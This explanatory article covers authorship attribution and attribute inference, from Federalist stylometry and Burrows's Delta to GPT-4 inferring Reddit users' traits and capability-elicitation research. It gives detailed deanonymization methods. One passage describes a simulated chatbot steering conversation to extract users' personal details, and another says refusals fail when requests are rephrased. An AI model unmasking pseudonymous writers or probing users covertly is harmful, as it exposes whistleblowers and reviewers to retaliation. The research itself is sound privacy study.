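# How easily language models can be made to infer who wrote a text

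## What a text reveals about its author, and what it means to elicit an ability

Authorship analysis is the study of what a text reveals about its author, such as their age, sex or home town, what else they have written, and sometimes their name. It used to require a specialist or a purpose-built statistical program. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work when a user pastes in a text and asks. How accurate they are, and how easily users can get an answer from them, matters to people who expect to stay anonymous when they write, from peer reviewers to whistleblowers.

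An invented example shows what there is to find. Someone posts this under a pseudonym on a forum about public transport:

> Ferry's off again, third day running, so I covered the late clinic on my own. As I keep saying, they fund the sailings they timetable and not the ones that sail. Nobody at the council will own it, which is daft.

Most readers could infer an attribute or two from this comment. The writer works in health care, probably on an island, and "council" and "daft" suggest Britain. Someone who has also seen a gardening forum user complain that the council "funds the timetable, not the boat" may suspect that the two accounts belong to the same person. And a reader who has spent years reading an island doctor's signed newspaper columns, and knows his grievance about ferry subsidies, may be able to name the writer from the comment alone.

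### Five tasks

Researchers treat these as separate tasks, and the main difference between them is what the guesser must have before starting.

| Task | Question | What the guesser needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | What is the author's sex, age, location or income? | General knowledge of how different people write and what they write about |
| Authorship attribution | Which of these candidates wrote it? | A list of candidates, usually with writing by each |
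| Authorship verification | Did this particular person write it? | A suspect and a sample of the suspect's writing |
| Open-world identification | Who wrote it? | No list, but some knowledge of the author from elsewhere |
| Account linking | Do these two accounts belong to one person? | Both profiles, or one profile and a pool to search |

The vocabulary is not quite settled. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, a survey of the field, use "profiling" for what the table calls attribute inference. They also divide attribution into a closed-class version, where the true author is certainly on the list, and an open-class version, where the right answer may be "none of these". Open-class attribution is much easier than open-world identification, despite the similar name, because the guesser still has a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues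 (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, pose the open-world task by giving the model a single text and asking for the author's name, with no web access, tools, candidates or writing samples.

The standard formal definition of attribute inference comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). Given a text *t* that a user *u* wrote, the model returns a set of attribute-value pairs, such as (location, Melbourne), and a pair is correct if the value is true of *u*. According to the paper, language models reduce the setup needed. Earlier profilers had to collect a large set of texts whose writers' attributes they already knew and train a classifier on it, whereas an off-the-shelf model needs only a prompt.

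Account linking is a search problem. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker one query profile and a large set of candidate profiles, and the attacker either returns the best match or declines to answer. The size of the set matters because a random guess that would be right half the time with two candidates, one of them correct, would almost never be right with ten thousand.

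Each of these tasks can also help with the others. Linking a pseudonym to another profile reveals the author's name only if that profile is signed. Attributes that look harmless individually narrow the set of possible authors when combined. Lermen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's estimate that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

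### Style, content and memory

The ferry comment offers evidence about its author in both its style and its content. The style includes the clipped opening with no article and the afterthought added after a comma. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, has traditionally looked for habits like these in spelling, punctuation and function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "which" that writers use whatever their subject. The content includes the ferry, the clinic and the complaint about funding. Staab and colleagues give another example of a content cue, a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The commenter never mentions a city, but GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

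One way to see the difference is to hide the content and look at what remains. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes a technique called POSNoise, which replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with tags for their part of speech and leaves function words and punctuation unchanged. The last sentence of the ferry comment becomes roughly "Nobody at the NOUN will VERB it, which is ADJECTIVE." This removes the council and the British slang but keeps the sentence's structure, which a program can compare with that of other sentences.

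In practice, style and content are hard to separate. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether they can be separated at all, and cites earlier work by Mikros and Argiri, who found that many supposedly topic-neutral features varied with the topic. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which models the style of some 40,000 authors, acknowledges that there is "no perfect way" to separate them. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses the term "topic confusion" for models that learn to tie an author to a subject instead of a style. Such a model would score well on a test where the doctor is the only candidate who writes about ferries, but it would then attribute every ferry complaint to him and miss him when he wrote about roses. A content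 cue is as useful as any other to someone trying to unmask the doctor, so mixing style and content is a problem only for claims about *why* a method works and whether it will work on new subjects.

Another kind of evidence comes from the model's memory rather than the text. During training, a model processes a great deal of writing by and about particular people, and some of that information stays in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Memorisation in the usual privacy sense means that a model repeats a passage from its training data. When a model uses memory to identify an author, the text can be new, but the model must have retained information about the person who wrote it.

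Desai and colleagues report a case that shows how content, style and knowledge of the candidates combine. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, correctly named the writer of a signed review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, with a stated confidence of 27%. Its explanation cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist reading of a debate about income and happiness, and British spelling with faintly non-native syntax. According to this explanation, the content narrowed the candidates to a few specialists and the style ruled out most of those. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, so the case is only an illustration. Getting from these cues to a name also requires knowing who the specialists are and how they write, which the model could only have learned in training here. A model with a web browser can look such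 things up, as the agents that Lermen and colleagues built do to find people.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of the leading models to count how often a person appears there, so Desai and colleagues use a proxy they call familiarity. They give the model only a name or username, ask it to rate from 0 to 3 how well it knows that person, and average the ratings from two separate calls. This self-report is crude, but a tester can collect it before showing the model any text.

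### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Developers first produce a base model by training a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Knowing who is writing helps predict what comes next, which is presumably why people experimenting with base models in 2023 found that the models guessed facts about their users. They called this ability "truesight". Developers then train the base model further to act as an assistant that follows instructions. This second stage can require a lot of human input. Meta used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements for the chat versions of Llama 2, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025).

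Either sort of model can be prompted or fine-tuned to perform a task. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task. A few-shot prompt adds a few examples with their answers, and a many-shot prompt adds as many as will fit (Wen and colleagues used 160 for one task). Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on examples. The answers in the examples may be golden labels, which are the correct answers supplied with a dataset, or they may come from a less reliable source, such as the model itself. Wen and colleagues used the model's own answers, on tasks that included guessing which of two blog posts a man had written.

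When one of these methods succeeds where a plain question failed, it may have brought out an ability the model already had or given it a new one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer a useful informal test for telling these apart in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the skill. For translating single words from French, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. Models do sometimes fail by accident to exhibit capabilities they possess. The paper cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

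In authorship inference, a prompt that lists the verbal habits of men and women is a dictionary in this sense. Signed samples from each candidate are a less clear case, because attribution normally includes them, but adding them to an open-world test makes it a different, easier test. The definition covers only prompting, whereas people generally use "latent ability" to include what a little training can bring out as well.

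For training, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to put a number on the difference. Train a model on *n* labelled examples in order, and before each one record how badly the model predicts the label. Then compare each of those losses with the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

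$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example *i* before the model has trained on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new data. The total, called the excess description length, estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model learned from the labels. Random labels give a total near zero because nothing in them carries over to new cases. A large gain in performance from very few bits suggests elicitation, while a gain that takes many bits suggests teaching.

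A single example can unlock a whole skill if the model can already apply the right rule and only needs to know which one that is. Donoway and colleagues explain this with a toy case, adapted here. Suppose a model sees two blog posts and the bare question "A or B?", and could apply any of eight rules, such as choosing the longer post, the angrier one, or the one by a man. If seven of the rules give A for this pair and the eighth gives B, a single example labelled B identifies the rule the questioner wants.

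Experiments on real models support this. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance, and in many cases only a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (individual weights) can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* tested tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, so we need separate evidence on whether guessing facts about authors behaves the same way. The distinction matters in practice because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability but face a higher barrier when the model has to be taught it. The model can get the same poor score on a plain question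 in either case, so the two can look identical from outside.

### Scoring the guesses

Suppose a model reads ten comments by ten different people, names an author for each, and states a confidence in per cent:

| Confidence | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

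A model that names an author for each of ten targets and gets five right has an accuracy of 50%. If it gives no name when its confidence is below 50, it answers five times and gets four right. Precision, the share of guesses that are right, rises to 80%. Recall, the share of all ten targets that it identifies, drops to 40%. Raising the threshold to 70 brings precision to 100% and recall to 30%. Somebody who wants to unmask *anyone* in a crowd can accept low recall, so a model with modest accuracy can still be a serious threat.

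AUC (short for "area under the curve") measures how well a score separates one group from another. Pairing every right guess in the table with every wrong one gives 25 pairs. The right guess has the higher confidence in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/25, or 0.84. A score with no information would have an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect score would have an AUC of 1. Here, AUC doesn't measure how often the model is right, only how well its confidence distinguishes right guesses from wrong ones. Desai and colleagues use AUC to check how well a familiarity rating separates the Reddit accounts that a model can identify from the ones it can't.

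Precision also depends on whether the true authors are in the pool of candidates. If an author is missing, any name the model gives for their comments is wrong. Lermen and colleagues mostly assume that each query has a true match in the pool, which they call the best case for the attacker, and vary that assumption in a separate analysis.

### The argument and what would test it

Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) relays the popular version of the worry from the writer Kelsey Piper: an employer will soon be able to paste an anonymous review from the job site Glassdoor into an AI and learn which former employee wrote it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

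1. Language models hold the ability to infer who wrote a text, or facts about the author.
2. Cheap methods bring that ability out.
3. The results are accurate enough to do harm.
4. Present safeguards do not prevent it.

To show that a model has the ability, researchers have to test it on texts it can't have seen alongside the answer, such as private documents or writing newer than the model. It also has to score higher than a guesser who used only the topic or always gave the most common answer. Showing that a model *lacks* the ability is much harder, because there may always be a better prompt. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have found latent capabilities in models long after release. The most convincing evidence that a model lacks the ability would be that it still fails after fine-tuning on many correctly labelled examples.

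An ability is easy to elicit if a zero-shot prompt, or training with few or no labels, comes close to what the same model does with a full set of golden labels. It is harder to elicit if good results depend on thousands of labelled texts, or if researchers using a "label-free" method chose its settings with labels without saying so. The money and time required also matter. Lermen and colleagues argue that models threaten pseudonymity mainly by lowering the cost of work that a skilled investigator could already do. If that is right, a model could matter a great deal without being better than the investigator.

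Whether a given accuracy does harm depends on how someone uses the answer. A stalker can check a shortlist of three by hand. An employer who acts on a single guess harms someone even when the guess is wrong, and perhaps more so. The most relevant evidence is high precision on people who resemble the real targets. Experiments are most likely to overstate an attacker's precision here, because researchers need to know who wrote each text and so tend to study people who never hid their identity. If accuracy collapsed for careful writers, or for those with little public writing, the argument would apply only to people who could still be identified.

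Safeguards include a model's refusals, tools that strip out personal details, and rewriting a text to disguise its style. The test is whether an ordinary user can still get the answer with them switched on. A refusal offers little protection if rephrasing the request gets around it, or if it holds in a company's app but fails when a programmer queries the same model directly. A defence would be strong evidence against the premise if it reduced a determined guesser's accuracy to chance and left the text still worth posting.

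## Stylometry: measuring an author's style

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote a series of anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists later attributed to Hamilton and to Madison named different authors for twelve of these *Federalist* papers, and historians were still arguing about who wrote them in the twentieth century. Mosteller and Wallace (1963) used the dispute as a test case for statistics in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, which summarized a book they published the following year. Modern stylometry more or less began with this work. In *The Exact Analysis of Text*, Nerbonne (2007) still considered the book unequalled in some respects.

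Sentence length was useless for telling Hamilton and Madison apart, because in the undisputed papers Hamilton averaged 34.55 words per sentence and Madison 34.59. But they used some very small words at different rates. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once per six thousand.

Function words like "upon" make good evidence because even a fairly short essay contains many of them and writers rarely think about them. Their rates also stay fairly steady when the subject changes, whereas any author will use a word like "war" more in an essay about armies than in one about voting. Mosteller and Wallace called such words "contextual" and considered them dangerous.

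To turn counts into a verdict, they compared how probable each count would be if Madison had written the paper and if Hamilton had. One of their simplified examples has Hamilton using "also" once in 4,000 words and Madison once in 2,000. A 2,000-word paper that contains "also" four times is then about ten times as probable under Madison's rate as under Hamilton's. If the words are roughly independent, the evidence from all of them adds up on a logarithmic scale:

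$$\log\frac{P(\text{Madison}\mid x)}{P(\text{Hamilton}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Madison})}{P(\text{Hamilton})} + \sum_{i}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{Madison})}{P(x_i\mid \text{Hamilton})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the count of word *i*, and the first term on the right represents what the reader believed beforehand. With thirty words, the sum favoured Madison for all twelve papers. The odds were weakest for No. 55, at more than 200 to 1. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact odds. Switching to a different standard model of how word counts vary changed the odds for one paper of known authorship by a factor of 22,000.

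### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates and carefully chose which words to count. In 2002 John Burrows proposed a much simpler method that works with a longer list of candidates. It takes the most frequent words in a collection of texts and measures how much the disputed text differs from each candidate's writing in how often it uses them.

Write $f_i(D)$ for the rate of word *i* in text *D*, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the mean and standard deviation of that rate across the collection. The z-score $z_i(D) = (f_i(D)-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ gives the number of standard deviations by which the text is above or below average on that word. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text *D* and those of the candidate's known writing *A*:

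$$\Delta(A,D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(D)\right| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|f_i(A)-f_i(D)\right|}{\sigma_i}$$

Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the second form holds because the mean cancels out. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the method's guess.

Suppose a batch of anonymous posts about ferries has two suspected authors, a doctor and a harbourmaster. The table gives invented rates per thousand words.

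| Word | Standard deviation | Anonymous posts | Doctor | Harbourmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 52 | 60 | 50 |
| which | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| so | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |

For the doctor, the three scaled gaps are 8/8, 1/2 and 0.5/1, so Delta is 2/3, or 0.67. For the harbourmaster they are 2/8, 4/2 and 2.5/1, which gives 1.58. The doctor has the lower Delta, so the method picks him. Without the division by the standard deviation, the gaps would add up to 9.5 for the doctor and 8.5 for the harbourmaster. The method would then pick the harbourmaster, even if the doctor wrote the text, because "the" is so common that the gap in its rate outweighs the other gaps.

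Delta always picks out a nearest candidate, so it cannot show that the real author is missing from the list. It also depends on the texts being comparable, and Stein and Argamon conclude that it is suitable only for documents of the same well-defined type. Researchers often remove some words from the word list before using Delta. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) leaves out pronouns, along with words that appear in too few of the texts, because these may reflect the story more than the writer.

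The method is more than twenty years old, and researchers are still improving it. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, tested new variants on literature in four languages. They also split each distance into contributions from individual words, so that a scholar can check which words an attribution depends on.

### From hand-picked features to learned ones

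Word rates miss a lot of what makes writing distinctive, such as spelling and punctuation. Character n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive characters, catch some of this without anyone having to list the habits in advance. The three-character runs in "daft" are "daf" and "aft". Counts of these runs over many posts reflect word endings, favourite abbreviations and whether someone puts a space before a dash. They also reflect the topics someone writes about, such as ferries. The standard baseline for authorship verification at PAN, a series of shared tasks in which teams try their programs on the same problems, compares runs of four characters. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) compares newer methods against this baseline.

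Writeprints, a feature set from the 2000s, combines many kinds of evidence about an author's style. *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016) used a version that covers word lengths, richness of vocabulary, letter sequences, digits, punctuation, function words, parts of speech and misspellings, as well as ordinary words and phrases. A classifier then learns from each candidate's known writing which features set that person apart. Similar features can also help predict a blogger's sex or age.

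Later systems learned which features to use, so nobody had to pick out words like "upon" by hand. LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations, 2021) is a neural network that converts several excerpts by one writer into a single vector, a list of numbers that can be compared with other such lists. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) explains that training pulls together the vectors of texts by the same author and pushes apart those of different authors. Once trained, LUAR can compare people who were not in its training data, so an investigator with a new suspect needs samples of the suspect's writing but doesn't need to train a model.

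### Prediction as a measure of style

Another approach measures how well a model trained on only one author can predict a disputed text, without using features. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this "predictive comparison" in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They trained each model on 643,041 tokens (words or pieces of words), about four times the length of *Pride and Prejudice*, and held back one book by each author for testing.

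The measure is cross-entropy loss, the average surprise of the model at each token of a text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The researchers stopped training each model when its loss on its own author's books fell to 3.0, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Without a common stopping point, a model that had trained for longer might predict every book better, and its author would appear to have written them all.

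They repeated the procedure with ten random choices of test book and training passages. The author's own model always had the lowest loss, so the method matched every book to the right author. They also tested it on the fifteenth *Oz* book, whose authorship was disputed. The publisher originally credited it to L. Frank Baum, but scholars now generally attribute it to Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series. The model trained on Thompson's *Oz* books predicted the text better than the one trained on Baum's, which agrees with the scholars' attribution.

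The test was about as easy as possible, with eight famous novelists and hundreds of thousands of words from each. The method also needs a separate model for every candidate, which Stropkay and colleagues acknowledge could take too much computation with hundreds or thousands of candidates. The more relevant finding here is that a model trained to predict the next token, as base models are, learns an author's habits without being instructed to look for them.

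### A hundred thousand bloggers

Until 2012, researchers had mostly tested stylometry on short lists of suspects, so there was little reason to think it threatened ordinary people online. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley then tried it on 100,000 blogs. Narayanan writes in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that the previous limit for methods based purely on style was about 300 authors.

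Narayanan describes the problem in terms of bits of information. People differ in how often they choose "since" over "because", but the choice typically provides less than one bit of information about who is writing. Singling out one person from 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so the program has to combine many such habits.

The team reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, including the rates of function words, the frequency of capitalised words and patterns from grammatical parse trees. They deliberately left out topic words. For each test, they removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had the program rank all 100,000 blogs as possible sources.

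The top guess was right 20% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right one time in 100,000. The right blog was among the top twenty guesses 35% of the time, and a list that short can be checked by hand. When a blogger had 40 to 50 known posts rather than the average of 20, the top guess was right 30–35% of the time.

Letting the program abstain helped even more. When it answered only the cases where its estimated confidence was highest, precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while recall fell by half, to about 10%. In a pool of this size, the program could still correctly identify some 10,000 people, and a blogger has no easy way to find out whether they are one of them.

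The attack needed known writing by every candidate, and a skilled team spent more than two years on the project. Narayanan also thought that people could defeat it by deliberately changing their style by hand. These limits on large-scale stylometry in 2012 are a useful baseline for judging how much easier language models have made identifying authors.

### Longer lists, shorter texts, different genres

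In *Authorship Attribution*, Koppel, Schler and Argamon describe the simplest version of the problem, which has a small, closed set of candidates, plenty of writing by each, and a reasonably long anonymous text. Accuracy falls when any of these conditions isn't met.

Adding candidates lowers accuracy because each one's writing might happen to resemble the text more closely than the real author's does. The decline is often gradual, as Narayanan and colleagues found when they added authors. Overdorf and Greenstadt tried pools of 10, 25 and 50 authors and saw a clear decline for blogs but little change for Twitter feeds.

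Short texts are a more basic problem, because they may not contain the words being counted. Hamilton's most distinctive habit was using "upon", which he did three times per thousand words. We would expect about six instances in a 2,000-word essay by him, but only 0.3 in a 100-word forum comment. If his uses were scattered at random, about three in four of his comments would not contain the word.

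Learned embeddings can get more out of a short text, but they also work better with more text. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a test on blogs of LUAR, an embedding model trained on Reddit. Its scores separated same-author from different-author comparisons with an AUC of 0.76 when given a single post and 0.96 when given five. A simple measure of word overlap had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A pseudonymous writer's long posting history is therefore much more revealing than any one comment.

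The older methods lost the most accuracy when the genre changed. Overdorf and Greenstadt collected writing by people who had openly linked a blog or Reddit account to a Twitter account, and split it into 500-word documents. Standard methods identified 83.5% of authors when the known and anonymous texts came from the same kind of site, but 34.3% when they came from different kinds. Twitter's 140-character limit at the time presumably contributed to the drop, because people dropped or abbreviated words to fit.

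In one experiment with ten bloggers and their tweets, keeping only the features that changed least between sites lowered accuracy from 37.6% to about 31%. The features that distinguished people best were also the ones that changed most. It helped to add other people's writing from the target site to the training data, so that the classifier could learn what tweets in general look like, and to pool the results from several documents. With the best combination of methods, accuracy recovered to as much as 70%.

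The bloggers study included a milder version of this test. About 2,000 people had listed more than one blog on their Google profiles, and the program tried to match one of a person's blogs to the other. Its top guess was right about 12% of the time, compared with 20% for posts from the same blog. Letting the program abstain helped here too, raising precision to over 50% while halving recall.

### The topic confound

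Some of the drop from 83.5% to 34.3% may be due to topic confusion, where a classifier associates an author with a subject instead of a style. Writeprints counts topic words like "ferry" as well as grammatical habits, and people may discuss different subjects on different sites even if they write the same way.

Mosteller and Wallace measured this problem in 1963. In one analysis, they grouped words by how closely tied to a subject they seemed, then chose and weighted them using half the papers of known authorship and tested them on the other half. "Upon" separated the two men by 3.3 standard deviations on the first half and 3.8 on the second. The separation fell from 1.3 to 0.3 for the words they had judged possibly highly contextual, and from 2.7 to 0.9 for a group of other meaningful words. Some decline is normal when researchers pick the best-looking words from a long list, but it was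 much smaller for the function words.

A classifier meant to recognise an author's style can rely heavily on content. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) describes one such classifier, which identified the author of real research abstracts 53.2% of the time. On abstracts that a language model had generated with the same content but without the author's style, it still scored 31.0%, which is far above chance and more than half its accuracy on the real abstracts. The comparison separates style from content only approximately, because changing a text's style also changes some of its content.

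Researchers can try to reduce the influence of topic during training. One method trains a model to tell apart people in the same conversation. If both are arguing about ferries, the word "ferry" doesn't help distinguish them. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises work that applied this idea to posts from 100 Reddit communities and produced style vectors that depended less on content than earlier ones did. Other approaches hide content words at random, as *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* recounts, or train separate networks for style and content, as *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* proposes.

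Alternatively, a tester can control for topic by making sure that a candidate's known writing and the disputed text are about different things, or that all the candidates write about the same thing. Another check is to reveal only the text's topic. In such a test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a current language model named authors more often when it had the full text than when it had only the topic.

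The *Oz* books are a natural experiment of the second kind, since Baum and Thompson wrote about the same invented country. Stropkay and colleagues also tried their two *Oz* models on one book by each author that was set elsewhere, and each model still predicted its own author's book better. They then retrained all eight authors' models on altered texts. The models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors when only content words were left in, five with only function words, and three with only parts of speech. Both kinds of word evidently carry information about the author, but neither alone did as well as the full text.

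Restricting a program to function words doesn't always help either. Earlier researchers found that it helped identify novelists across genres, but Overdorf and Greenstadt saw no significant improvement when they tried it on blogs and tweets.

The blog-to-blog test is probably the best of the older evidence that style alone can identify people on a large scale. The program used no topic words, and it matched some pairs that people found hard to match by subject or style. But a person's two blogs may still have shared a subject or tone, and even function words vary somewhat with both, so the 12% may not all be due to style.

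## Inferring age, sex, place and other attributes from text

Guessing an author's sex takes at most one bit of information, compared with about 17 to single out one blogger among 100,000. Before language models, researchers studied how groups of writers differ, using large collections of text by people who had given their age and sex.

### Blogs and Facebook posts

Researchers still use the Blog Authorship Corpus, which Schler, Koppel, Argamon and Pennebaker described in a 2006 paper. Wen and colleagues used it in their test of guessing which of two posts a man wrote. The corpus holds 681,288 posts by 19,320 people who were writing on blogger.com in August 2004, with about 7,250 words per person. All the bloggers reported their own gender and age, and some also gave their industry and astrological sign, so a 16-year-old who claimed to be 25 is labeled as 25.

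The researchers assembled the corpus in a way that makes age easier to guess than it would be for a random blog. Every blogger is in one of three age groups, 13–17, 23–27 or 33–47, so a program never has to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Each group is half male and half female. A program that always guessed the youngest group would get the age group right 43% of the time, and one that always guessed "female" would get the sex right half the time.

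Some of the features that separated the bloggers by sex also separated them by age. Argamon and colleagues sorted bloggers' vocabulary into 20 themes. They found that the themes typical of men became more common with age and those typical of women less common, according to *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013). A program that relied on these themes would tend to mistake teenage boys for women and older women for men.

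Schwartz and colleagues used a much larger collection, the Facebook updates of about 75,000 volunteers who had also taken a personality test. Psychologists had mostly counted words from lists they drew up in advance, such as a list of body parts. This team instead tested every common word and short phrase, plus 2,000 automatically generated topics, for correlation with age, gender and personality. A model built from these features predicted gender with 91.9% accuracy for people who were not in its training data, compared with about 62% for always guessing "female".

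Many of the differences are unsurprising. As people get older, they go from writing about homework to writing about semesters, then new jobs, then sons and daughters. They also use "I" steadily less with age, and "we" more from about 22. Other differences are harder to spot. For example, men tend to write "my wife" or "my girlfriend", while women more often put a word other than "my" before "husband" or "boyfriend".

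Most of these cues are weak individually. When the researchers repeated the gender analysis on 50 people, no word or phrase showed a statistically significant difference. With 500 people they found seven, and with 50,000 they found 13,152. The volunteers wrote an average of 4,129 words each, which gave the model many small differences to combine.

### What GPT-4 inferred from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether language models could infer a writer's personal attributes without training on labelled authors. They took 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, written between 2012 and early 2016, from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as city forums. They asked nine models to infer eight attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

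The researchers labelled the Reddit profiles themselves because the users had not filled in a survey. Two people spent a week reading the profiles and recording each attribute they could infer, how certain they were, and how hard it had been to infer on a scale of 1 to 5. Unlike the models, they could see which forum a comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. The test used the 1,066 labels that they were at least "quite certain" about.

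GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses did so 95.2% of the time. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% on first guesses and the largest 66%. GPT-4's accuracy varied considerably between attributes:

| Attribute | Form of the answer | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Two options | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | Free text | 92.7% |
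| Relationship status | Four options | 91.5% |
| Location | Free text | 86.2% |
| Age | Within five years, or a matching range | 78.3% |
| Occupation | Free text | 71.6% |
| Education | Six options | 67.8% |
| Income | Five options | 62.5% |

The 95.2% figure is less impressive than it looks. About a quarter of the labels were for sex, which had only two possible answers, so two different guesses were certain to include the right one. The location result is more striking, because GPT-4 could have named any place in the world and its first guess was usually right.

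GPT-4 was also roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the two readers. They worked for 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, while GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. These figures are from 2023. The paper notes that, soon after it was first published, newer versions of GPT-4 cost a third as much.

The main weakness of the test is that human guesses served as the correct answers. If a reader and GPT-4 both mistook a woman who posted about beards for a man, GPT-4's guess counted as correct. But when two readers labelled the same profiles and both were fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those.

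The test also leaves out any facts the readers could not infer. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, and the readers labeled 1,184 of them, or 28%. So the 85.5% is GPT-4's accuracy on facts that a careful reader could infer from the comments. Its accuracy on all eight attributes of a randomly chosen user would presumably be much lower.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation towards clues about the user. For ethical reasons, other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with invented identities and instructions not to reveal them. The chatbot guessed location correctly 60.3% of the time, age 49.6%, and sex 67.9%, which is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

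### Tests with independent answers

Datasets that are already labelled avoid some of these problems. Staab and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter users from a 2018 PAN competition, with 100 tweets from each. It identified the author's gender 90.2% of the time with no training. The best competition entry, which had trained on 3,000 labelled authors, scored 82.2%. The comparison is approximate because the researchers didn't have the official test set and instead used a sample of the competition's training data.

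Another experiment, in 2024, used OkCupid dating profiles, whose writers had stated their details. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, about 300 words from each profile and a plain question, such as whether the writer was male or female. They included a few examples, mainly so that it would answer in one word.

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 | Always giving the most common answer |
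|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| Education (college or not) | 79% | 56% |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% |
| Age (30 and under, or over 30) | 66% | 53% |

Because 93% of the authors were straight, labelling everyone straight would have been far more accurate than GPT-3.5, which misjudged the sexuality of a third of them. At most 7% were gay or bisexual, so the model must have labelled at least 26% of all the authors as gay or bisexual when they were straight. Its similar accuracy on sexuality and age therefore doesn't show that the two are equally easy to guess.

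The researchers also recorded the probability GPT-3.5 gave to each answer, and these probabilities did contain some useful information about sexuality. The raw probabilities for sexuality and age were worse than the population averages. After the researchers adjusted them using profiles with known answers, the probabilities were better than the averages for all five attributes. So a few profiles with known answers may help even when the model can guess without training.

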